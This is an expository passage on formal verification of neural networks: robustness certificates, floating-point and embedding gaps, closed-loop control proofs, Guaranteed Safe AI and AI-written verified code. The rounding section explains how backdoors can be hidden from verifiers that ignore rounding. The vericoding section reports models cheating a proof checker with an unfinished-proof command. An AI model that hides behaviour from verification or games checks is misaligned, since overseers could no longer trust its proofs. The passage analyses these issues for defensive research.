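Most of these certificates concern local robustness, so a figure such as 66.04 percent certified accuracy is measured over 10,000 test pictures. A new picture has no certificate until someone runs the verifier on it.

*Global* robustness covers every input at once. A definition can't usefully require any two inputs within a small distance of each other to get the same answer, because only a network that always gives the same answer could meet it. If a network tells cats from dogs, then somewhere between a cat and a dog there are two almost identical pictures that it labels differently. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses definitions that take account of the network's confidence, a number it computes for each answer. In the stricter definition, if the network is confident about one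 input, every input nearby must get the same answer. In the weaker one, which the paper introduces, two nearby inputs must get the same answer only if the network is confident about both.

Suppose a network labels a picture "dog" with 95 percent confidence and a slightly altered copy "cat" with 60 percent. With a threshold of 80 percent, this pair breaks the stricter rule but not the weaker one. If the system passes every answer below 80 percent to a person, the weaker rule may be enough.

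A verifier has to follow two inputs through the network together, and it should track the difference between them because bounding each output separately is too loose. In the small example network, suppose two inputs differ by at most 0.1. Separate bounds put each output between 0 and 1, so the outputs might differ by 1. Tracking the difference gives a tighter bound. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, so each unit contributes at most 0.1 and the outputs differ by at most 0.2, though the true limit is 0.1. Athavale and colleagues do this with zonotopes, one for each input and one for the difference.

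They say the previous tool for this kind of robustness had handled networks of up to 15 ReLUs. Theirs handled an ACAS Xu network with 300 and another network with 500, which uses 561 sensor readings to work out whether someone is walking, standing or doing something else. For the second network, the tool took 1.4 seconds to prove the stricter rule for every possible combination of readings, with changes of up to 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1 and a confidence threshold of 60 percent. For the ACAS Xu network, which has only five inputs, it took nearly two hours to prove the same rule at a threshold of 70 percent, and only for part of the input space.

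The number of possible inputs doesn't explain this difference. Athavale and colleagues note that the sensor network's developers trained it with a penalty on the size of its weights, which is known to make other kinds of verification easier. The ACAS Xu network also has more layers, so errors have more chances to build up. Even the sensor network became hard to verify when the allowed change grew to 0.01. At that setting, the tool used the weaker rule and proved robustness at a threshold of 90 percent and found a counterexample at 60 percent, but it ran out of time at 70 and 80 percent.

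Global robustness covers far more cases than a local certificate, but it guarantees only stable answers, not correct ones. For example, an ACAS Xu network that always advised "clear of conflict" would satisfy both rules.

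## The gap between what is certified and what is run

A certificate is a statement about a mathematical function, but the computer runs a program that approximates this function. The function also works on numbers, while people mostly care about the stop signs or sentences those numbers represent. A proof can therefore be correct and still not apply to the system that somebody uses.

### Rounding

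Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, which can have unlimited digits. Computers usually run networks with 32-bit *floating-point* numbers, which have about seven significant digits, and round after every operation. As a result, the order of operations can change the answer. For example, 16,777,216 + 1 + 1 is 16,777,218, and a computer using 32-bit numbers gets this answer if it adds the two ones first. If it adds from left to right, it gets 16,777,216, because it can't store 16,777,217 and rounds each sum back down.

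Rounding can break a property that someone has proved. The SoftSign function, which some networks use in place of the ReLU, is

softsign(x) = x / (|x| + 1)

In exact arithmetic, x/(1 + x) rises as x rises from zero. Manino and colleagues give an example in which a 32-bit program's result falls instead, from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at about x = 15.000003, where the true value is slightly above 0.9375. The error comes from adding 1 to x in the denominator. The numbers that the computer can store are twice as far apart just above 16 as they are just below it, so the program has to round the sum. Here it rounds up, which makes the denominator slightly too large and the result slightly too small.

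An error in the eighth decimal place is usually harmless, but it can matter if a proof leaves little room or if someone sets out to exploit it. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe both cases. Jia and Rinard wrote an algorithm that searches for inputs on which a certified network breaks its certificate because of rounding. Zombori and colleagues built networks with backdoors, or hidden behaviours that an attacker can trigger, which a verifier can't detect if it ignores rounding. A short expression shows how this is possible:

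(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 − x

This is zero for every x in exact arithmetic, so a verifier that assumes real numbers will correctly find that it has no effect. In 32-bit arithmetic, it is 0 when x is 2 but −1 when x is 1. A developer who multiplied it by a large weight could make the network's output when run completely different from its output in the proof.

A certificate does carry over to the program if its margin is larger than the rounding error. Suppose the limit on an output is 1, a proof shows that the exact output never exceeds 0.9, and rounding can't shift it by more than 0.01. The program then stays within the limit too. Calculating the possible rounding error would also expose the trick above, because the result would be suspiciously large. Some verifiers include rounding in their bounds. PyRAT's developers say in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues that their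 tool does this when it runs on an ordinary processor.

To bound the rounding error, however, an analyst must know which operations the program performs and in what order. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that ONNX, the file format in which verifiers usually receive networks, does not record this. Its documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in a single sentence, as taking an input and a filter and computing the output. The software that runs the file may merge layers, divide a sum among many processors, or pick whichever method of convolution seems fastest at the time. The same file can therefore give slightly different results on different machines, or from one run to the next.

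Developers can avoid much of this by converting a network to integers, usually 8-bit, which add up to the same total in any order. But the converted network is a different function, so it needs its own proof and a different kind of verifier.

### Counterexamples and code

Rounding also affects counterexamples. A verifier may find an input that breaks the property in exact arithmetic, although the program gives an acceptable answer on it. VNN-COMP used to deal with this by accepting counterexamples that came within a small tolerance of breaking the specification. Suppose outputs above 1 are forbidden and a network's highest output is 0.99995. With a tolerance of 0.0001, both a reported counterexample and a proof that none exists would count as correct.

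Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules for 2026. A counterexample's input must now lie exactly within the allowed set, and the organisers run the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the output is forbidden, the counterexample counts, and any tool that reported a proof loses points. If the output is within 0.0001 of being forbidden, the tool that reported the counterexample is not penalised, but the counterexample does not count against other tools' proofs. These rulings are repeatable but can still be wrong in borderline cases, because the organisers' software also rounds, and another version might give a different result.

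The direct solution is to verify the program itself, including its rounding. General-purpose program verifiers can do this in principle, but they did badly in the tests by Manino and colleagues. The test programs, written in C, range from single functions such as SoftSign to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and each has a known answer. For functions of one number, the researchers could find the answer by trying every input, since a 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible values.

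The verifiers could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. The results barely improved when Manino and colleagues supplied the full code of mathematical functions such as tanh, whose exact results differ between software libraries, so these functions do not seem to be the main reason. Most of the tools had improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after a smaller version of the test set came out. For now, though, a developer can get proofs about an idealised version of a large network or, sometimes, about the actual code of a very small one.

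### Numbers and meanings

Before a network can process an input, other software has to turn it into numbers, for example by resizing a picture or rescaling a speed. Cordeiro and colleagues call this step an embedding. The *embedding gap* is the difference between the properties people want, which are about pictures or speeds, and the properties a verifier can check, which are about numbers.

Their simplest example is a yes-or-no input, which the software encodes as 0 or 1. A verifier that considers only these two values has to treat them as separate cases, and thirty such inputs would have about a billion combinations. Developers therefore usually let the input be any number from 0 to 1, including values like 0.97 that don't stand for anything. A proof for the whole range still covers both real answers, so the worst this over-approximation can cause is a false alarm about a value like 0.97.

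The set of pictures a verifier checks can also leave out inputs that matter. A stop sign seen from a slightly different angle is still a stop sign, but many of the brightness values in its picture change a lot. The people who proposed the competition's traffic-sign questions list perspective, shade, faded colour and lighting among the things that make signs hard to recognise. However, their questions cover only pictures in which each brightness value changes separately, by at most 15.

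In another set of questions in the competition, a *generator* network draws a picture of a vehicle from five numbers, one for its distance and four for the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs and checks that the estimate is close to the distance given to the generator. A small change to an input now corresponds to a recognisable change in the scene, such as a vehicle slightly further away. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can draw, and someone has to check by observation that these resemble what a camera would record.

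Text is harder still. The competition's sentence classifiers, from a benchmark called safeNLP, each have about 4,000 parameters and take 30 numbers as input, so separate software must first convert a sentence into these numbers. A question sets a lowest and a highest value for each number, so the allowed inputs form a box in 30-dimensional space.

Verifiers can settle such questions, but what the answers mean for sentences depends on which sentences are in the box. A proof about the box can show that rewording a request never changes its label only if the rewordings are inside it. The verifier can't check whether they are, because the software that converts sentences into numbers is not part of the network. "Take two tablets" and "take ten tablets" might get similar numbers, while "the dose is a pair of pills" gets quite different ones. The box around "take two tablets" would then include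 "take ten tablets", which may need a different label, and leave out "the dose is a pair of pills", which needs the same one. Proving that everything in this box gets the same label could therefore prove that the network mislabels a sentence. A counterexample might also be a point that no sentence produces. A larger box would include more rewordings, but also more sentences that mean something else.

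Cordeiro and colleagues set out three proofs that a full argument would need. The first shows that the network has some numerical property. The second shows that any network with this property, together with its embedding, treats the real objects correctly. The third shows that the whole program then works. The paper also describes Vehicle, a language in which developers can write the embedding along with the specification. This works well when the embedding is a formula, such as a conversion from miles per hour to a number between 0 and 1. When the inputs are sentences, someone would also have to define "means the same" precisely enough for a proof.

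### A certificate for GPT-2

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* reports certificates for the output of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. GPT-2 turns each token of a prompt into 768 numbers. The test lets every one of these numbers change by up to a given amount, the radius, and asks whether the most likely next token stays the same. The paper's other GPT-2 tests use prompts of eight tokens, or 6,144 numbers, and it gives no separate length for this one. The researchers tried 50 prompts at each radius and also ran an attack program that searched for changes that would alter the answer:

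| Radius | Prompts certified | Prompts on which the attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
| 0.002 | 40% | 90% |

For the 20 most likely next tokens, the method calculates how each token's score responds to small changes in the input. It approximates the response as a straight line, adds an allowance for error, and encloses the result in a shape related to the zonotope. For the other 50,237 tokens, it bounds how far the numbers in the network's last layer can move and uses that to get a cruder bound on how much any token's score can rise.

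The researchers estimated the limit on this movement by changing the input at random 20 times, measuring how far the last layer's numbers moved, and doubling the largest result. The allowance for error in the straight-line part also comes from sampling. But 20 random changes can't rule out a larger movement somewhere else in a space of thousands of dimensions, so these certificates are not proofs in the sense used so far. An earlier version multiplied by 1.5 instead of 2, and the attack broke two of its certificates. Raising the factor to 2 removed both failures and cut the share of prompts certified at radius 0.002 from 54 to 40 percent. The attack broke none of the 115 remaining certificates, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers had raised the factor in response to failures on these same tests.

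They also give a formula for a guaranteed upper limit on the error. For a small test network with four layers, this limit was between about 75 and 2,000 times as large as the sampled estimates. This gap does not show that the estimates are safe, although the researchers take it as a sign that they are. A safe estimate must be at least as large as the true error, and an estimate far below a guaranteed limit could easily be below the true error too.

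The certificates also cover very little text. The researchers measured the distances between the 30,522 tokens of BERT-tiny, a much smaller model than GPT-2, but did not measure GPT-2's own tokens. They defined the distance between two tokens as the largest difference in any one of the numbers that represent them. The closest two tokens were 0.030 apart, which is 15 to 30 times the certified radii of 0.001 to 0.002. In BERT-tiny, then, even a region of radius 0.002 around a prompt contains no other prompt. A typical token is about 50 times that radius from its nearest neighbour.

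If GPT-2's tokens are spaced at all similarly, each certified region contains only one text, the original prompt. If people can only type text, the certificate then adds nothing to running the model once on that prompt. It would matter if someone could alter the numbers directly, as some attacks with access to a model's internals do. The certificate also covers only the next token, so certifying a 100-token answer would take a further argument at every step. Like other robustness certificates, it guarantees that the answer is stable but not that it is good.

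Researchers can build regions that contain other texts. The synonym certificates described earlier covered real word substitutions, though for a recurrent model that classifies documents. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* includes a region that spans five paraphrases of a sentence and is up to 3,500 times as wide as the small ones. But the researchers used it only to study attention in BERT-tiny's first layer, not to certify any model's output.

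### Language models as simpler machines

An analyst could try to replace a whole language model with a simpler machine that existing methods can handle, instead of following small changes through the model. A *weighted automaton* has a fixed number of states and, for each token, a weight for every move from one state to another. To compute its output for a text, the automaton multiplies the weights along each path that the text can take through the states, then adds the products. Existing algorithms can compare such automata and check their properties for texts of every length.

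*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for turning a one-layer transformer into a weighted automaton. The procedure uses a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending, up to some maximum length. Each entry is the transformer's output on that beginning followed by that ending. If every row is a combination of the same ten rows, for example, an automaton with ten states can reproduce the table exactly. If the rows are only approximately combinations of those ten, the automaton is also approximate, and its error depends on how closely the combinations match the rows.

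For GPT-2's vocabulary, a table limited to beginnings and endings of at most two tokens would have about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns, or more than 10¹⁸ entries. Agarwal and colleagues say that computational demands like this kept them from trying the procedure on real transformers. They also propose a test that uses samples of a model's output to check whether the model behaves like a given automaton, but the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the length of the text too.

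*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents a method that does run on real models, with up to seven billion parameters. Its tool, LLMchecker, starts from one fixed prompt and builds a tree of possible continuations. At each step it keeps the likeliest tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen share or it reaches a maximum number of tokens. It groups all other tokens into a single state and follows them no further. The result is a *Markov chain*, a machine that moves between states with fixed probabilities. A model checker can calculate exactly how likely the chain is to reach a state with some property, using a program supplied by the user to score each text for that property.

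The continuations in their tests were between two and ten tokens long. Some of the results were:

| Prompt | Property | Model | Tokens added | Share kept per step | Probability found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The player won because" | Leans male | Mistral-7B | 5 | 80% | 3.65% |
| "The player won because" | Leans female | Mistral-7B | 5 | 80% | 0.30% |
| "Lolita, light of my life," | Closely matches the novel | Gemma-7B | 5 | 90% | 33% |
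| "The exam was" | Positive in tone | Gemma-7B | 4 | 90% | 10% |
| "Our story" | Easy to read throughout | Gemma-2B | 10 | 60% | 1.58% |

These probabilities are exact for the chain, but the chain leaves out most of what the model could write. If the tool keeps 80 percent of the probability at each of five steps, it follows only 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, to the end. It may follow even less, because it stops at the maximum number of tokens even if it hasn't reached the chosen share. In the readability test, ten steps at 60 percent could leave as little as 0.6 percent. The low figure for "easy to read throughout" may therefore be due more to the texts the tool dropped than to the ones Gemma wrote.

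The chain is the reverse of an over-approximation. It can show that a bad output has at least a certain probability, but a result of zero does not show that the model never produces one. An analyst could get a sound upper limit by counting "everything else" as bad. To keep the dropped share below 1 percent over five tokens, the tool would have to retain about 99.8 percent of the probability at each step. If that took 100 tokens per step, the tool would have to score ten billion continuations. The Mistral-7B chain for "leans male" had about 255,000 states and took over 13 hours to build and check. Sampling would often be the better choice, because the 3/n rule applies however long the continuations are.

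The scoring program creates a gap at the model's output similar to the embedding gap at its input. The bias test, for example, detects whether a text leans towards male or female terms, which is at best a rough sign of prejudice. The result also applies to only one prompt. When Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with near-synonyms, "athlete" and "champ" led to male-leaning text much more often than "contestant" and "jock" did, so even an exact result for one wording can be a poor guide to another that means almost the same.

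## Proofs about a system in the world, and about its outputs

Even a proof that covers the actual program, rounding included, is only about outputs, and whether an output does harm depends on what happens next. "Turn left" can prevent a collision between aircraft in one encounter and cause one in another, and the network's weights alone don't determine which. A proof about harm therefore also needs a *world model*, a mathematical description of the surroundings that predicts the effects of the system's actions.

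### Following the system round the loop

A network that controls a system affects its own later inputs. For example, it might read a car's position and speed and choose how far to turn the wheel, which changes the next readings. *Closed-loop verification* follows every possible starting state round this loop at once. The verifier encloses the starting states in a shape, bounds the actions the network could choose for any of them, and uses the equations of motion to enclose every state the car could be in at the next reading in another shape. It then repeats these steps from the new shape. If no shape touches a forbidden state, the car is safe for as many steps as the verifier has computed.

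As with the layers of a deep network, the bounds at each step are computed from the loose bounds of the step before. Suppose a car is up to 1 metre to either side of the centre of its lane, and at each step a controller moves it back by half its distance from the centre. After ten steps, the car is within a millimetre of the centre. But a verifier that uses intervals records only that the car's position is between −1 and 1 and that the correction is between −0.5 and 0.5. It does not record that the correction always points towards the centre, so its next bounds run from −1.5 to 1.5. The bounds grow by half at every step, and after ten steps they extend about 58 metres to either side of the centre.

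Better verifiers, such as those that use zonotopes or linear bounds, track how the correction depends on the position. In this example, they compute x − x/2 as exactly x/2. With a real network and realistic equations of motion, a small error remains at each step, and over hundreds of steps these errors can still accumulate and make the proof fail.

Developers of closed-loop verifiers compare their tools every year. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest comparison, in which four tools tried 12 problems. Some of the results were:

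| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps its distance when the car ahead slows | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 0.5 s | Proved, 0.1 s |
| Pendulum swings into a target range | Proved, 4 s | Proved, 0.6 s | Proved, 4 s | Violation found |
| Drone rises to a set height and stays there | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 58 min | Unsettled | No result |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | Unsettled | No result |
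| Robot avoids an obstacle, robust training | Proved, 2 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 8 s | Proved, 33 s |
| Cart balances a pole | Proved for a smaller starting set, 227 s | Unsettled | No result | No result |
| Spacecraft keeps to a speed limit while docking | Unsettled | No result | Unsettled | No result |

The networks are all small, with at most a thousand units, and the tools' proofs of the problems as originally specified cover between 1 and 20 seconds of motion. The set of solved problems had barely changed since 2025, although JuliaReach had become about three times faster on some of them.

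To prove the drone safe, CROWN-Reach had to split the set of starting states into 1,024 boxes and follow each one separately. JuliaReach could prove it safe only for a starting set a hundred times narrower in each of six dimensions, which has a trillionth of the volume. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so balancing for ten seconds takes 500 control steps, and Sasaki and colleagues suspect that most tools fail for this reason. For the docking spacecraft, simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's bounds exploded. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the specification, a speed limit that is a nonlinear function of distance. There is also little room for error, since in the worst corner of the starting set the spacecraft is already within 2 percent of the limit.

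As with image classifiers, training made a large difference. The two robot controllers have the same size and task, but the developers trained one on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified that controller about 180 times faster than the other.

The tools gave different results for the pendulum because they used different world models. Three of them modelled a controller that updates its action every 0.05 seconds, as the problem specified. The fourth, immrax, can only model a controller that reacts continuously, and in that model the pendulum reaches the target range too late. The same network is therefore safe in one model and unsafe in the other, and a proof applies to a real pendulum only if its controller updates as modelled.

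### Collisions that single-step proofs missed

Each of the ACAS Xu proofs described earlier covers only one moment, not what the aircraft do next. A series of turns that each look sensible can still end in a collision, for instance if the advice keeps switching between left and right.

Bak and Tran checked the whole loop for the early ACAS Xu networks. They rounded the aircraft's positions and speeds to a grid, so the networks could receive only a finite number of inputs. Working backwards from collisions, they computed which grid cells could lead to a collision one step later, then which cells could lead to those, and so on. If this search had never reached a state in which an encounter could begin, it would have proved the rounded system safe. It did reach such states, so they made the grid finer until they found encounters in which the original networks, without rounding, also let the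 aircraft collide.

The analysis assumed perfect sensors, aircraft that follow advice instantly and an intruder that flies straight. These favourable assumptions would weaken a proof of safety, but they make a collision stronger evidence against the networks, which failed even under easy conditions.

The 2026 comparison included a related problem involving vertical advice. One aircraft is descending towards another about 130 feet below it, and the specification requires them to stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for the next ten seconds. The eight cases combine four rates of descent with two assumptions about how hard the pilot responds. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved three cases safe and found violations in the other five, each in less than half a second.

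These violations are less alarming than they sound, because they reflect problems with the specification more than with the networks. Four of the five occur at the two fastest rates of descent, where the benchmark's own equations show that even the strongest pull-up it allows, a third of the acceleration of gravity, can't always keep the aircraft 100 feet apart. No network could have met the specification there. The aircraft are also still 15 seconds from meeting horizontally when the test ends.

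### When the input comes from a camera

All these controllers receive exact positions and speeds, but a driverless car has to work them out from pictures. Nobody has equations for how every street looks in every light. Researchers can instead model the camera and the network that interprets its pictures as a table of how often the two together are wrong, and by how much.

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) did this for a standard simulated task in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. A network estimates the car's position from noisy pictures. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 1,008 tiles, collected 100 pictures for each, and counted how often the estimates were off and by how much. If 90 of 100 estimates are right, the true rate could be from about 82 to 95 percent,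 so their model, an *interval Markov decision process*, gives a range for each probability. A model checker then calculates the car's chance of success using the probabilities in these ranges that are worst for it.

This is an over-approximation that relies on statistics. If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, the real chance of success is at least as high as the calculated one. Peper and colleagues report a chance of at least 99.91 percent for the car, but from starting points close to the goal and at or near top speed, where the car only had to keep going for a few more steps.

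In the other task, an agent has to reach a target whose position it can only estimate. The agent succeeded in all 1,000 trial runs, but the proved minimum was only 58 percent. Tile size also had a large effect on the proved minimum. In a separate test, it was under 4 percent with tiles 1 unit wide and about 70 percent with tiles 0.75 units wide.

The ranges hold for pictures like those in the original data. To test whether they still hold somewhere new, Peper and colleagues collect fresh data there. For each tile, they work out which error rates are plausible given the new data, draw many sets of rates at random from these, and calculate the share that falls within the old ranges. They use the median share across all tiles as their confidence that the old proof still applies. This confidence was between 65 and 78 percent for four data sets from the original conditions, and zero for all ten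 data sets in which they had shifted the position estimates by a constant amount.

The apparently perfect separation was measured on shifts so large that the agent failed in about half of its runs or more. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts, which a developer would most need help noticing, because they couldn't establish whether these counted as new conditions. Because they use the median, the figure could also stay above zero even if the network were badly wrong in nearly half the tiles. The model assumes that once the car's position is known, the error at one moment is independent of the error at the next, but a low sun can dazzle a real camera for many moments in a row.

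### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose extending this kind of reasoning to the most capable AI systems. A world model predicts what the system's actions would lead to, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier establishes how well the system meets the specification within the world model. The result could be a proof that harm never occurs, an upper limit on its probability, or an estimate of that limit that becomes more accurate the longer the computer runs.

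They rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Weak version | Intermediate version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Assumptions hidden in the training data | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | Models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| Specification | Human judges' intuitions | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Everything people might want in every context |
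| Verifier | Ad hoc tests | Automated search for failures, with no measure of what it has missed | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

A proof about a driverless car might combine a rigorous physical model of its sensors with a much looser model of pedestrians. Dalrymple and colleagues don't expect anyone to predict accurately what people will do, so they suggest that the model include a set of things each person might do, and that the proof hold for all of them. This makes the model an over-approximation, so it will cause false alarms if the set is too large, as Seshia and colleagues expected for rush-hour traffic.

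They also suggest a simple way to allow for a faulty world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour's drive. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for the hour is about 96.5 percent, which is far too low for a car. Someone also has to justify the value of ε. By the 3/n rule, supporting one in a million would take three million observed steps without an error, so the proof still depends on tests, though they test the world model rather than the AI.

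### Can anyone build the world model?

Critics doubt that such models are possible for the dangers people worry about most. They argue that a proof works on symbols, and that biology and chemistry have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. For example, proving that a DNA synthesis machine never makes anything harmful would require predicting what any sequence could do in a human body. In 2022, a leading whole-cell simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with complete rules, the prediction would need data on the body's initial state, and a 2024 map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

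The critics add that existing proofs about machines fall far short of this. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but it covered faults in the code, not the landing. They conclude that we won't soon have strong proofs about what an AI system does in the physical world, only guarantees about rough approximations of that world over short periods.

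Advocates answer partly by proposing weaker guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a DNA machine that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. This requires a list of forbidden sequences and a reliable way to recognise them, but no simulation of the body. The machine would not stop a new pathogen that isn't on the list. A more conservative machine could reject every sequence that nobody had shown to be harmless, but it would also block a good deal of legitimate research. Dalrymple and colleagues' more ambitious version keeps the estimated risk of each sequence below a cautious limit. This requires a model of how molecules cause disease, so the critics' objection applies again.

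They also reply that the objection applies to every approach to safety. Any method relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model makes these beliefs explicit so that other people can challenge them. This is true, but testing a car on real streets can reveal things that nobody thought to model, such as a mattress in the road. A proof covers the mattress only if the model's assumptions happen to allow for it.

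Their boldest reply is that if an AI system can plan reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But people might not be able to use them, because the AI's model of the world might be as hard to read as the rest of its weights. Also, an AI that wanted to do harm would need only one plan that works, whereas a proof of safety has to cover every plan the AI could try.

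A more modest design avoids part of this dispute. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, say that applying formal verification directly to large models raises severe problems of scale and specification. They recommend building simpler parts around the model. A monitor checks what the machine is doing, and a verified backup controller takes over when the monitor detects danger.

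Suppose engineers have proved that the backup can bring a car safely to a stop from any state in a set S, and that the monitor always hands over control before the car leaves S. The car is then safe whatever the large model does, and the number of behaviours the model could show doesn't matter, because the proof assumes nothing about them. The proof still depends on the equations for how the car brakes and on accurate readings of where the obstacles are. If those readings come from a camera, the problems of perception apply to the proof too. S also has to be large enough for ordinary driving, or the backup will keep stopping the car.

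### ARIA's change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, is spending £59 million on a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple originally directed. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that the programme at first aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through "gatekeepers" that verify what it does.

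The plan has since changed twice. In late 2025 ARIA cancelled a round of funding for a team to develop specialised AI for this work, because the programme's leaders had come to expect many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon by default (ARIA, 2025). ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. By May 2026 Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and the programme turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page lists eight new projects that share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical machinery, but first-round projects will run to their scheduled end.

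ARIA says it made these changes because AI advanced faster than expected, and does not say that the world models failed. The changes are therefore not evidence that the critics were right, but money has moved from physical systems towards software, where the world model is much easier to write. To model even a narrow domain, supply chains for medicines, one of the programme's teams interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models.

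The programme's tools are also meant to support proofs that don't have to follow a system step by step. In the lane example, the square of the car's distance from the centre falls to a quarter of its value at every step. This fact alone proves that the car will never drift outwards, however long it drives. Mathematicians call such a quantity a *Lyapunov function*. For something like a power grid run by a neural network, nobody could write one by hand, so Ammann proposes training another network to serve as one. A small, trusted program would then check that the second network has the required property.

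### Proofs about what an AI produces

The same division of labour works when an AI writes software. A language model can write a program and a proof that the program is correct, and a proof checker can check the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers this one of the best uses for language models, because it doesn't matter if they make up nonsense. The proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model has to try again.

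Such proofs used to be too expensive for most software. The usual example is seL4, the core of an operating system, with 8,700 lines of code. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. For CompCert, a program that translates the language C into machine instructions, the proofs are eight times as long as the program, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

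Language models can now do some of this work. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested how often language models could write both a program and its proof from a formal specification. In one task, the program has to add two binary numbers written as lists of 0s and 1s. For any two valid lists, the specification requires the result to be a valid list whose value is the sum of theirs. If the checker rejected an answer, the model received the error messages and could try again, usually up to five attempts in all.

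The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, 44 percent in Verus, a similar tool for the language Rust, and 27 percent in Lean. The three sets of tasks differed, and Dafny and Verus find much of each proof automatically, while Lean leaves more of it to the model. These figures are from September 2025, and today's models would probably do better. On easier tasks, where the program already exists and only the proof is missing, the success rate in Dafny had risen from 68 to 96 percent in a year.

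Most of the tasks required a single function. Larger proofs have needed more human help. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, written when Claude Code was new, reports that the tool could complete many complex proof steps by itself but still needed an expert to act as its "project manager".

### Where the specification comes from

A proof checker can't detect a bad specification. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, and the proof is easy. Bursuc and colleagues found a handful of specifications in their own collection that allowed trivial solutions like this. Some had lost a requirement in translation from one language to another, and others had been incomplete from the start. They also had to screen the models' answers for cheating, such as using a Lean command that marks a proof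 as unfinished but still lets the file compile.

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes verification as the question "did I build the system right?" and validation as "did I build the right system?" AI is making the first question much easier to answer for software. Ammann expects that, as this happens, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. Part of the ARIA programme is about helping them do this.

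Code suits this method because a programming language defines exactly what each instruction does. This gives the verifier a world model that is accurate as long as the compiler and the processor work properly. Programs also have a structure that proofs can use. To prove the binary addition program correct, one can show that it handles one digit and its carry correctly, and that if it works for lists of some length, it also works for lists one digit longer. Together, these two steps prove that it works for lists of every length, of which there are infinitely many.

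Most of what people ask of a chatbot has no comparable specification. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and on many facts about their circumstances, so stating the requirement precisely would take a very detailed world model. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but that would take a reliable way to read its beliefs from its weights. A measurable substitute, such as a list of forbidden topics, may match people's judgement in ordinary cases and fail badly once a capable system is working to satisfy it.

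Some outputs fall in between. If an AI proposes a schedule for a set of power stations, a verifier can check that no line in a model of the grid would carry more than its limit. The verifier has to check only that schedule, however many others the AI might have proposed. But the proof applies to the real grid only as far as the model is accurate, and it covers only what the specification mentions. The second limit applies to code as well. A program proved to add two numbers correctly could also send a copy of them to a stranger, unless the specification rules that out.

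## Simplified accounts of a network's internals as evidence

The binary addition program has a short proof because it handles every digit in the same way. A trained network may have similar regularities, even though nobody wrote them in. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* look for them by studying a network's weights and the numbers that pass through it to work out what method it has learned. If they found a short, accurate description of that method, an analyst could draw conclusions about all the network's behaviours at once.

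### Shorter proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether a simplified account of a network's internals can shorten a proof of its performance. They trained 151 very small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to try them all. On average, the models got 99.92 percent right.

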